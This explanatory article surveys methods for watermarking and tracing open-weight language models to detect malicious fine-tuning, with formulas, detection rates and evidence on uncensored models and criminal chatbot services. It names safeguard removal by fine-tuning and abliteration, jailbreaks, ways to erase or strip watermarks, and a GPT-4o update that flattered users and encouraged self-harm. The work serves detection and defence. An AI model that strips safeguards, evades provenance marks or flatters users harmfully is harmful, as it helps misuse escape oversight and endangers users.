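# Watermarking and Tracing Open-Weight Language Models to Detect Malicious Fine-Tuning

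## What malicious fine-tuning is and what a mark could reveal

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Malicious fine-tuning is further training to remove the model's refusals or to give it harmful abilities, such as writing malware. It takes place on the user's own computers, where the model's developer cannot see it. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that might show up afterwards: hidden statistical patterns in the text a model writes (text watermarks), signatures planted in the model itself (fingerprints), and statistical signs that one model descends from another. How much a trace can reveal depends on what people have done to the model since its release and on what an investigator wants to know.

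### Open weights and the ways people change them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, publish the weights as files, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face.

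The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Withdrawing the download slows a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing copies keep working. Content filters also help little, because a filter shipped with the weights is separate software that the user can switch off.

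Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an add-on of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Businesses and researchers routinely use both forms to adapt a model to a language, a profession or a house style.

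The same methods serve harmful ends. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used the term "malicious fine-tuning" for an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says developers should test for this kind of alteration before releasing weights. The term also covers training just to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. A related technique, abliteration, suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly, without training. Developers can use tamper-resistant training to try to make a model resist such changes, but it has had limited success so far.

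Three further operations matter for tracing, because a mark has to survive them as well:

- **Merging** combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them.
- **Quantization** stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a laptop.
- **Pruning** sets some weights to zero, or cuts out whole layers, to make the model smaller.

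Some modifications are much more common than others. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 11,598 "uncensored" models from Hugging Face, meaning models without working safeguards. They traced 8,644 of these to quantization, 744 to merging and three to pruning. A mark that quantization destroys would miss about three quarters of the models in that collection, even if it survived fine-tuning.

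### Evidence of misuse

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models, examined 212 malicious applications from 2023. Fourteen were services that sellers advertised on underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where users can build chatbots. Of the 212, 93% offered malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites. One seller, WormGPT, took in about $28,000 in less than two months.

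Very little of this involved open weights. Of the 198 public projects, 196 ran on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, generally using jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. The study identified the underlying model for seven of the services on sale, and only one of them, FreedomGPT, used a fine-tuned open model. The study is therefore good evidence that a market exists, but rather weak evidence about malicious fine-tuning. It does show that withdrawing a closed model can shut down services that depend on it. Three of the services (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working when OpenAI retired the models behind them in January 2024. FreedomGPT, which used a downloadable model, was among the four still running in March.

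The researchers also looked for output from these services in real attacks, comparing phishing messages and pages they had generated themselves with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages. They found no match, but this is weak evidence about how often criminals use the services, because a slightly different prompt produces different text. A text watermark would in principle make such a search easier, since an investigator could test each email for the watermark without first having to reproduce the email's text.

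The supply of altered open models has grown a great deal since then. The most detailed recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month after that. A language model classified the models and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports a simpler count of more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags saying their safeguards had been removed.

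These totals are not directly comparable. The 11,598 models that Lin, Li and colleagues collected include some that nobody had altered, such as the original Mistral-7B, which never had safeguards to remove. None of the totals measures how many models are in criminal use. By every count, though, thousands of models without safeguards are publicly available.

Taking a model down has limited effect on this supply. According to 10a Labs, other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often on different sites. One account published 936 compressed copies before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and other copies of those models remained in circulation.

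### Five questions about a suspect model

Discussions of watermarking often treat "detecting misuse" as one task. It is at least five, and they call for different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did this model, or a descendant of it, write this text? | The text, and a key that reveals the model's watermark |
| Does this model descend from that one? | The ability to query the suspect model, or its weights |
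| Has this model changed since release? | Its weights, to set beside the published ones; queries give weaker evidence |
| Was the change harmful? | Queries that test its behaviour, ideally with its weights as well |
| Who made it? | Records outside the model, such as accounts, payments and server logs |

The choice of mark depends on what an investigator can access. A moderator looking at a suspicious post has only the text. An investigator who subscribes to an illegal chatbot can send it as many prompts as the seller allows, but cannot see its weights. Someone who finds a model on Hugging Face can prompt it and also examine its weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate why this matters in *Mark Your LLM*, where they trained models to give a fixed response whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. This mark works well for testing a chatbot but is useless for a text found online,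 because the person who generated the text had no reason to include the trigger.

Queries can sometimes identify a model that carries no mark. For three of the services in their 2024 study, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,114 responses from six candidate models, and it distinguished the six with a precision and recall of 0.87. However, it would have assigned a service running on any other model to one of these six.

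Anyone who has both the original weights and the weights of the model in question can easily check whether the model has changed by comparing the files. A mark that breaks when someone alters the model is therefore most useful when the weights are inaccessible, for instance when the model is offered through a paid service.

Tests can partly measure how harmful a model is. In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The models they had classed as uncensored answered without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. Such a test shows what a model will do, and comparing a derived model's weights with its base model's may add clues about what its training changed. Neither method identifies who altered the model. Everyone who downloads an open release receives the same file, so a mark inside it identifies the original developer but does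 not distinguish one downloader from another. The account that hosts a copy may also belong to someone who had no part in altering the model.

Today, an investigator would often have no announced mark to look for. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for establishing a model's provenance. Some developers may use one without disclosing it.

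### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags wrongly. A p-value describes a single result: it is the probability of a score at least this high if there were no mark. (That is different from the probability that there is no mark, given the score.)

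Suppose that a secret key divides the vocabulary at random into two halves, and that a watermarked model picks words from the favoured half 80% of the time. Other writers, who know nothing of the key, hit the favoured half about 50% of the time. A text of 20 words turns out to contain 16 favoured ones. If each word counts as an independent trial, the p-value is the chance of at least *t* successes in *N* trials, each with probability *p*₀:

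$$P(X \ge t)=\sum_{k=t}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p_0^{k}(1-p_0)^{N-k}$$

With *N* = 20, *t* = 16 and *p*₀ = 0.5, this comes to about 0.006, so a detector that flags every 20-word text with 16 or more favoured words has a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. Its true-positive rate is only 63%, because more than a third of the marked model's 20-word texts contain fewer than 16 favoured words. Detection is much more reliable on longer texts. With 200 words and a threshold of 119, the false-positive rate is below 0.5% and the detector catches practically every marked text.

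Xu and colleagues use the same formula for their secret triggers. They set *p*₀, the chance that an unmarked model gives the fixed response by accident, below 0.01. Even at 0.01, five hits in ten attempts would have a p-value of about 2 in 100 million, so a handful of queries can settle whether a model is marked when a short text cannot. They treat a p-value under 0.001 as a significant sign of a mark, one between 0.001 and 0.05 as a possible sign, and anything higher as no sign.

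### Origin, change and purpose

Marks that survive fine-tuning show where a model came from, while marks that break show that somebody changed the model. Neither kind shows whether the fine-tuning was malicious, because harmless fine-tuning affects marks in the same way.

Xu and colleagues trained a text watermark into the weights of Llama 2 and then put the model through common kinds of further training. In one version, training all the weights on general text raised the p-value for the model's texts from 3 in 10 billion to 0.3, which is no evidence of a watermark. A company adapting the model to medical records could erase the mark in the same way without knowing it existed. The secret trigger survived the same kind of training, with its p-value still extremely small, but nothing in the method would make it respond differently in a medical assistant and in a malware generator.

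A model's behaviour is also an uncertain guide to intent. Casper and colleagues point out that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a model that answers dangerous requests may have been fine-tuned by someone careless. People who remove refusals on purpose also have various reasons. A start-up called Abliteration sells a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, for security testing and offensive hacking work, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. A penetration tester and a criminal could both buy the model, and any mark in it would be the same for both.

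Figures on what people build with these models leave the same uncertainty. In the 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models and judged 14 to be malicious. Eleven of these offered role-play and three offered storytelling. All 14 were classed as "not safe for work", a category that included a chatbot imitating Hitler. 10a Labs used a broader definition and an automated classifier, and classed 25% of 1,643 applications as malicious. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve either legitimate or harmful users.

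## Building a text watermark into a model's weights

In most text watermarks, the software that runs the model adds the pattern by favoring certain tokens as it chooses each one. This works for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model, because the person who downloads the weights also chooses the software. The developer of an open model therefore has to put the preference for certain tokens into the weights, either by training the model further or by editing the weights directly.

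### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the design on which most later ones build. The earlier example had one favoured half of the vocabulary. Here the favoured part changes with every token. At each step, the software does four things:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
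2. It uses the generator to put a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
3. It adds a bonus *δ* to the logit of every green token. (Logits are the raw scores that the model gives to tokens.)
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token.

A bonus of 2 multiplies each green token's weight in the draw by *e*², or about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model has no strong preference for any token, the bonus raises the green tokens' total probability from 25% to 71%. The bonus makes little difference where the next token is almost certain. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack" and "Obama" is red, its chance is still above 99% after the bonus is applied to the green tokens. This protects the quality of the text, but also means predictable text carries almost no watermark.

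To check a text, a detector recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the z-score gives the distance from the expected number in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If a text has 200 tokens and the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, a writer who doesn't know the key should use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector finds 80, then *z* = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. If the count followed a normal distribution, an unmarked text would score that high about once in two million times.

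The true chance of 80 or more green tokens, by the binomial formula given earlier, is about two in a million, over four times the normal estimate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that detectors using the z-score have more false positives than their nominal rate suggests. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

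The method works very well on ordinary text. The researchers generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, using a green list of half the vocabulary and a bonus of 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and a detector with a threshold of *z* = 4 (about 128 green tokens) caught 98.4% of them. Its nominal false-positive rate was 3 in 100,000. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced a memorised human text. The detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the least predictable wording.

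The detector needs the key and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) but not the model, so a social media platform could run it on every post with little compute. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes later versions that use several preceding tokens to set each green list. Their detectors also work without the model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the watermark for proprietary models, and it depends on the provider controlling the software. It does not change the model's weights, so someone who runs an open model can avoid it by using software that does not add the bonus. They may do so unintentionally, since many popular programs for running models lack this feature.

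### Training the model to write watermarked text

The preference for green tokens can instead come from the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed watermark distillation, in which a "student" model running ordinary software is trained to imitate a "teacher" model running watermarking software. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher. The paper uses two versions of this training, each with its own loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

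In logit-based distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(f_w\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),x_{<t},\xi\big)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here *D* is a collection of ordinary texts, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of a text before position *t*, *f*_w is the watermarking rule with key *ξ*, and *θ* is the student's weights. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The texts need no watermark because the student learns from the teacher's adjusted probabilities, not from the words in the texts.

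In sampling-based distillation, the teacher first writes a large collection *D*_w of watermarked texts. The student then trains on them in the usual way, learning to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampling}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{x\in D_w}\sum_{t}-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Unlike logit-based distillation, sampling-based distillation does not require the two models to share a vocabulary. It uses only the teacher's text, so an outsider could copy a model's watermark this way without seeing the model's weights.

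Gu and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 2 7B, training on about 164 million tokens each time. They found watermarks harder to learn when the green list depends on more of the preceding text. The table gives their results for logit-based distillation, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text above a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

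| Preceding tokens that set the green list | Median p-value, watermarking software | Median p-value, distilled model | AUROC, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.80 |

Longer training makes the watermark easier to detect. With five times as many steps, the median p-value in the last row fell from 0.1 to 0.012. A fixed green list is the easiest for a model to learn, but it is also the easiest for an outsider to work out from the model's output.

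The watermark also reduces text quality somewhat. Researchers usually measure quality by perplexity, which is how badly a second, larger model predicts the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the second model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is generally better, although repetitive text also scores low. In these tests, unmarked Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.8, and the three distilled models in the table had between 17.3 and 17.7. Most of that increase comes from the large bonus. With a bonus of 1 and one preceding token, perplexity was only 13.1, but the median p-value rose to 0.007.

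A later comparison found that the student only partly learned a milder watermark. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) generated 200-token continuations of news articles with Llama 2 7B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 89% of the texts when the software added the watermark and 58% when a distilled model wrote them.

#### OpenMark: letting the watermark adapt to the model

In watermark distillation, the student learns the green list imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the original list. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *OpenMarkX* on Llama 3 8B with a bonus of 1, and found that distillation reduced the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.84. Their method, OpenMark, changes the watermark during training so that the model can learn it.

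OpenMark replaces the random green list with a small neural network, *M*. A frozen language model turns the ten preceding words into a list of numbers, which *M* uses to give every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The teacher is the original model with *δ* times these scores added to its logits. The student trains to match the teacher, as in logit-based distillation, but *M* trains alongside it towards the same goal.

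Without further constraints, *M* could reach that goal by giving every token a score of zero, which would leave no watermark to learn or detect. Xue and colleagues therefore add three penalties. The first keeps *M* from favouring the same tokens in every context, the second makes the scores in each context balance out across the vocabulary, and the third keeps the scores away from zero. To check a text, the detector averages the scores that *M* gives to the tokens in that text.

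A further addition prepares the watermark for changes to the weights. The researchers produce "anti-watermarked" text, in which the teacher favours the tokens that *M* scores low, and work out which small change to the student's weights would best fit it. This serves as an estimate of the change that would most quickly erase the watermark. The student then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta)+\beta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

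where 𝓛_sim measures the mismatch with the watermarked teacher and 𝓛_anti the mismatch with the anti-watermarked one. The bracket is the amount by which a step of length *α* in the estimated direction would improve the fit to anti-watermarked text. Keeping it small means that such a step does little damage, and *β* sets how much weight this has against learning the watermark. In tests the watermark did fade more slowly than a distilled green list when the model was trained further.

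Before any such change, OpenMark detected 92% of 200-token texts from Llama 3 8B at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 83% for a distilled green list. It also reduced quality less. Perplexity rose from 3.6 to 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the distilled green list, and accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 percentage points. Results were weaker for an AI agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. The detector recognised 82% of the agent's final answers, and the agent's task accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked agent.

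Running the detector requires *M*, the frozen language model and a threshold. The threshold has to be set from sample texts, because no formula gives the distribution of the average score on unmarked text. Xue and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of a sample of human-written texts exceeded it. On new material, it flagged 1.06% of human texts, 1.28% of unmarked texts from the same base model and 0.82% of texts from an unrelated model, Qwen3-4B. The threshold therefore carried over well to text from other sources, at least in the cases they tried.

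#### WAPITI: copying a watermark to fine-tuned versions

Developers usually release a chat version alongside the base model, and sometimes versions for mathematics or other subjects. These versions are much harder to watermark by distillation. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of combining a watermark with mathematical fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B: distilling the watermark into the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning a model that already had the watermark, and fine-tuning on watermarked solutions. Each time, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell almost to zero and the watermark was barely detectable. One reason was that the maths training set had only about 7,300 problems, whereas distilling a watermark takes around 320,000 samples.

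WAPITI avoids training the fine-tuned model at all. The developer distils the watermark into the base model once, subtracts the original weights from the result, and adds this weight difference to each fine-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{marked}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\lambda\left(\theta_{\text{base}}^{\text{marked}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The factor *λ* controls the strength of the watermark. The method relies on the observation that the weight differences from watermarking and fine-tuning are nearly at right angles to each other, so to a first approximation, adding one does not disturb the effect of the other.

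This worked fairly well on Llama 2. With *λ* = 1, the green-list watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 on the chat, question-answering and maths versions, and the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Perplexity was within 0.12 of its value when the software added the same watermark. On the chat version of Pythia, a smaller model, the AUROC was only 0.61, close to guessing. Chen and colleagues mostly report AUROC and median p-values, and readers cannot work out from an AUROC of 0.9 how many texts the detector would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

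The ordinary green-list detector works here and needs only the key and the tokenizer. The developer also has to keep the weight difference secret, because anyone who had it could subtract it from the weights.

### Editing the weights directly

Distillation takes thousands of training steps. Alternatively, a developer can use a secret set of random numbers as both the watermark and the key, adding them to some of the weights and later testing whether a text shows their influence.

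#### A random bias for each token

In many language models, the last layer has a bias for each token, a number added to the token's logit regardless of context. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a random number Δ to each bias, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* (written *ε* in the paper). Tokens with a large positive Δ then appear more often in the model's text, and tokens with a large negative Δ appear less often.

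A short calculation leads to the detector. Let *q*ₜ be the probability that the original model gives to token *t* at some step. After the change, its probability is

$$p_t=\frac{q_t\,e^{\Delta_t}}{\sum_r q_r\,e^{\Delta_r}}\approx q_t\,(1+\Delta_t)$$

The approximation holds if the added numbers are small and the probability is spread over many tokens, so that the denominator stays close to 1. The average value of Δ for the token that the model picks is then

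$$\sum_t p_t\Delta_t\approx\sum_t q_t\Delta_t+\sum_t q_t\Delta_t^2$$

Averaged over the random choice of key, the first sum is 0 and the second is *σ*². Each token of watermarked text therefore adds about *σ*² to the running total of Δ values, while a token written without knowledge of the key adds 0 on average. When the next token is nearly certain, the approximation fails and the token adds about 0 even in watermarked text.

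The detector adds up Δ over the *distinct* tokens in the text. On unmarked text, a sum over *n* distinct tokens consists of *n* independent draws, each with variance *σ*². The variances add up to *nσ*², so the standard deviation of the sum is *σ*√*n*. (One line of the paper's proof gives the variance as *nσ*, but the next line uses the correct value.) Counting a repeated token twice would add the same draw twice and make the sum more variable than this. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score:

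$$z=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{t\in\text{distinct tokens}}\Delta_t$$

The z-score follows a standard normal distribution on unmarked text and averages up to about *σ*√*n* on watermarked text. With *σ* = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, for example, the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 on unmarked text, and could average 25 on watermarked text, a z-score of 5. A threshold of 12.5, halfway between the two averages, would give a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

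Real text falls short of this ideal. When Christ and colleagues generated stories, essays and computer code of up to 300 tokens with OPT-1.3B, most of the passages had fewer than 100 distinct tokens, and many of those tokens were predictable. Among passages with at least 20 distinct tokens, the detector caught at least 80% once *σ* reached 0.5. A simpler detector that only counted tokens with a positive Δ did considerably worse, because it ignored how strongly the watermark favoured each one. Another language model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the passages similar grades for quality with and without the watermark, although grades from one model of that size are a rough measure.

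This design takes the least compute to embed and check of the open-weight designs, since the detector needs only the table of Δ values and the tokenizer. Christ and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the watermark without badly damaging the model. However, Xue and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no output bias. The developer therefore has to add one, which is conspicuous. The watermark also favours the same tokens in every context, which makes it about as exposed as a fixed green list.

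#### GaussMark: noise in the main weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds the random numbers to some of the model's weight matrices, which every model has. The key *ξ* is a list of independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, one for each weight that the developer changes. These changes no longer simply make the model favor certain tokens, so detecting their effect on the text requires a different method.

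It uses a gradient. For a given text *y*, the gradient of log *p*(*y*) states how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the log-probability that the original model gives to the text. Adding *ξ* to the weights changes that log-probability by roughly the inner product of *ξ* and the gradient: multiply each added number by the corresponding entry of the gradient, then add the results. A model with *ξ* in its weights tends to write texts that *ξ* makes more likely, so on its texts the inner product tends to be positive. The test statistic is

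$$\psi(y,\xi)=\frac{\langle \xi,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\rVert}$$

where *θ* stands for the original values of the weights that the developer changed.

On unmarked text this statistic has exactly a standard normal distribution. A text written without knowledge of the key does not depend on *ξ*, so its gradient is a fixed list of numbers *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. The inner product, *ξ*₁*g*₁ + *ξ*₂*g*₂ + …, is then a sum of independent normal variables with total variance *σ*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …). Dividing by the square root of that variance, which is *σ* times the length of the gradient, leaves a standard normal variable. This holds regardless of the text's author, length or predictability, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% over the random choice of key, both for human writing and for the output of any other model.

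The detector for the random bias works the same way, but in place of the gradient it uses a list with a one for each token that occurs in the text and a zero for every other token. A list with *n* ones has Euclidean length √*n*, which is where the *σ*√*n* comes from.

GaussMark changes the text very little, but it misses many watermarked texts. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it detected 79% of news continuations from Qwen3-4B-Base and 71% from Llama 2 7B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.16 for Qwen and from 6.55 to 6.78 for Llama. Adding more noise to the weights would make the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. The results also depend on which weights the developer picks, and finding a good combination of weights and noise level takes some searching.

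Xue and colleagues class GaussMark among the methods that require the user's original prompt, which an investigator would hardly ever have. The original formula does include the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues left it out in all their tests, and the argument for the normal distribution holds just as well without it. Running the detector does require the key, the complete original model, and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for each text.

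#### MarkTune: training on the detector's score

MarkTune is an attempt to get more detection from the same key. Adam Block worked on both methods. The developer first adds a small amount of GaussMark noise and then fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts and training reinforces those with high rewards. The reward is the GaussMark statistic itself, less a penalty for poor text:

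$$\mathcal{J}(\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta'}}\big[\psi(y,\xi)\big]-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}(\theta')$$

where *θ*′ denotes the weights in training, and *ψ* still uses the original model.

Reinforcement learning normally penalises a model for straying from its starting point. That penalty would work against the reward here, because a stronger watermark requires the model to move away from the original. Zhao and colleagues instead penalise distance from good text. Their standard for good text is either human writing or a stronger model of the same family. When they tried the usual penalty, MarkTune did no better than GaussMark at the same quality.

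With the new penalty, the method detected 96% of news continuations from Qwen3-4B-Base and 98% from Llama 2 7B, at perplexities of 5.04 and 6.75, both slightly lower than GaussMark's. On long answers to questions, which differ from the training data, it detected 94% and 93%. The false-positive rate is still exact, for the same reason as in GaussMark: the extra training changes only the marked model, so unmarked text remains independent of the key. Detection requires the same things as before, and the developer does the extra training only once.

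#### OpenStamp: green lists in the last layer

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) returns to green lists but builds them into the unembedding layer, the matrix *U* that turns the model's internal state *h* into one logit per vocabulary token. It replaces *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, so the logits become *Uh* + Δ*Wh*. The second term acts as the green-list bonus and varies with the context because *h* does.

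The added matrix is a product of three others, Δ*W* = *GSP*, which act on the internal state one after another:

- ***P*** rearranges the internal states so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
- ***S*** uses the rearranged state to select from a fixed set of green lists.
- ***G*** adds the bonus *δ* to the tokens on the selected list.

Because *P* groups passages by meaning, a paraphrase tends to select the same list as the original, which makes the watermark more robust to editing. Multiplying by a matrix cannot pick exactly one list, so several are usually active to some degree. The developer has to train *P* and *S*, but not the language model.

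A detector cannot simply count green tokens when several lists overlap. Bakshi and colleagues compare the probabilities that the marked and original models give to the text:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

A high value means the text is more probable under the marked model. On 200-token news continuations from Llama 2 7B, this method detected at least 99.9% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The marked texts had a perplexity of about 13.3, compared with the 11.8 that Gu and colleagues measured for the unmarked model in a similar test. At about the same perplexity, the random bias of Christ and colleagues detected 87%, while GaussMark and a distilled green list detected between 45% and 55%. The marked model's accuracy on three standard benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from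 the original model's.

Part of this advantage comes from the detector. The same likelihood comparison also detected the other watermarks better than their own tests did. However, the score's distribution on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text, so there is no general p-value and the developer has to choose a threshold from samples. The detector also needs both versions of the model, with the original unembedding matrix kept private.

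### The choice for a developer

The table gives the main results at a 1% false-positive rate, before any change to the released model. Perplexities depend on the model and the test, so they are comparable only between rows from the same source.

| Design | Texts detected | Perplexity | Needed to run the detector | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 58% | 7.04 (unmarked: 6.55) | Key and tokenizer | Zhao and colleagues |
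| GaussMark | 71% | 6.78 (unmarked: 6.55) | Key and original model | Zhao and colleagues |
| MarkTune | 98% | 6.75 (unmarked: 6.55) | Key and original model | Zhao and colleagues |
| Random bias | 87% | About 13.3 | Key and tokenizer | Bakshi and colleagues |
| OpenStamp | 99.9% | About 13.3 | Marked and original models | Bakshi and colleagues |
| OpenMark | 92% | 4.2 (unmarked: 3.6) | Network *M* and a small language model | Xue and colleagues |
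| WAPITI | Not given (AUROC 0.90–0.92) | 3.2–4.2 | Key and tokenizer | Chen and colleagues |

All the figures are for versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MarkTune and OpenStamp have the highest detection rates, but neither paper includes the other's method in its main comparison, so it is hard to rank them. GaussMark's results show how much detection rates depend on the settings. Zhao and colleagues detected 71% of GaussMark-watermarked texts from Llama 2 7B, while Bakshi and colleagues detected about half at one setting and 85% at another.

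None of the designs helps much if a model's unmarked weights are already public, because users can still download them. Bakshi and colleagues say this about OpenStamp. They have published watermarked versions of four popular open models, but these can only be demonstrations because the originals are still available. A developer has to decide on a watermark before the first release and keep the unmarked model private permanently.

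The choice of watermark also affects who can check for it. A platform could test millions of posts a day for the random bias or a distilled green list, because the detector only looks up numbers and adds them. But the platform would need the key, and the more organisations have the key, the more likely it is to leak. With GaussMark, MarkTune or OpenStamp, each check means running a full language model that the developer cannot share, so in practice the developer would have to offer checking as a service, and investigators would depend on the developer to keep it running.

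The designs also differ in how firmly a developer can state the risk of a false accusation. A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for a platform that checks every post, because it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written posts. With GaussMark and MarkTune, the developer can calculate that a threshold of 4.75 gives a rate of one in a million. For the same assurance with OpenMark or OpenStamp, the developer would need several million unmarked texts of the right kind, and the threshold might not hold for a different kind of writer. A stricter threshold also catches fewer marked texts, so detection rates on such a platform would be lower than those in the table.

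Finally, a watermark may be harder to detect in real use than in these tests. In most of the tests, base models continued news articles for 200 tokens, which produces plenty of unpredictable text in which to embed a watermark. Chat models give shorter and more predictable answers, and code is more predictable still. The weaker results for the OpenMark agent and for Pythia's chat version suggest that detection rates on such output could be noticeably lower. This matters especially for misuse, because malicious code was the main offering of the criminal services described earlier.

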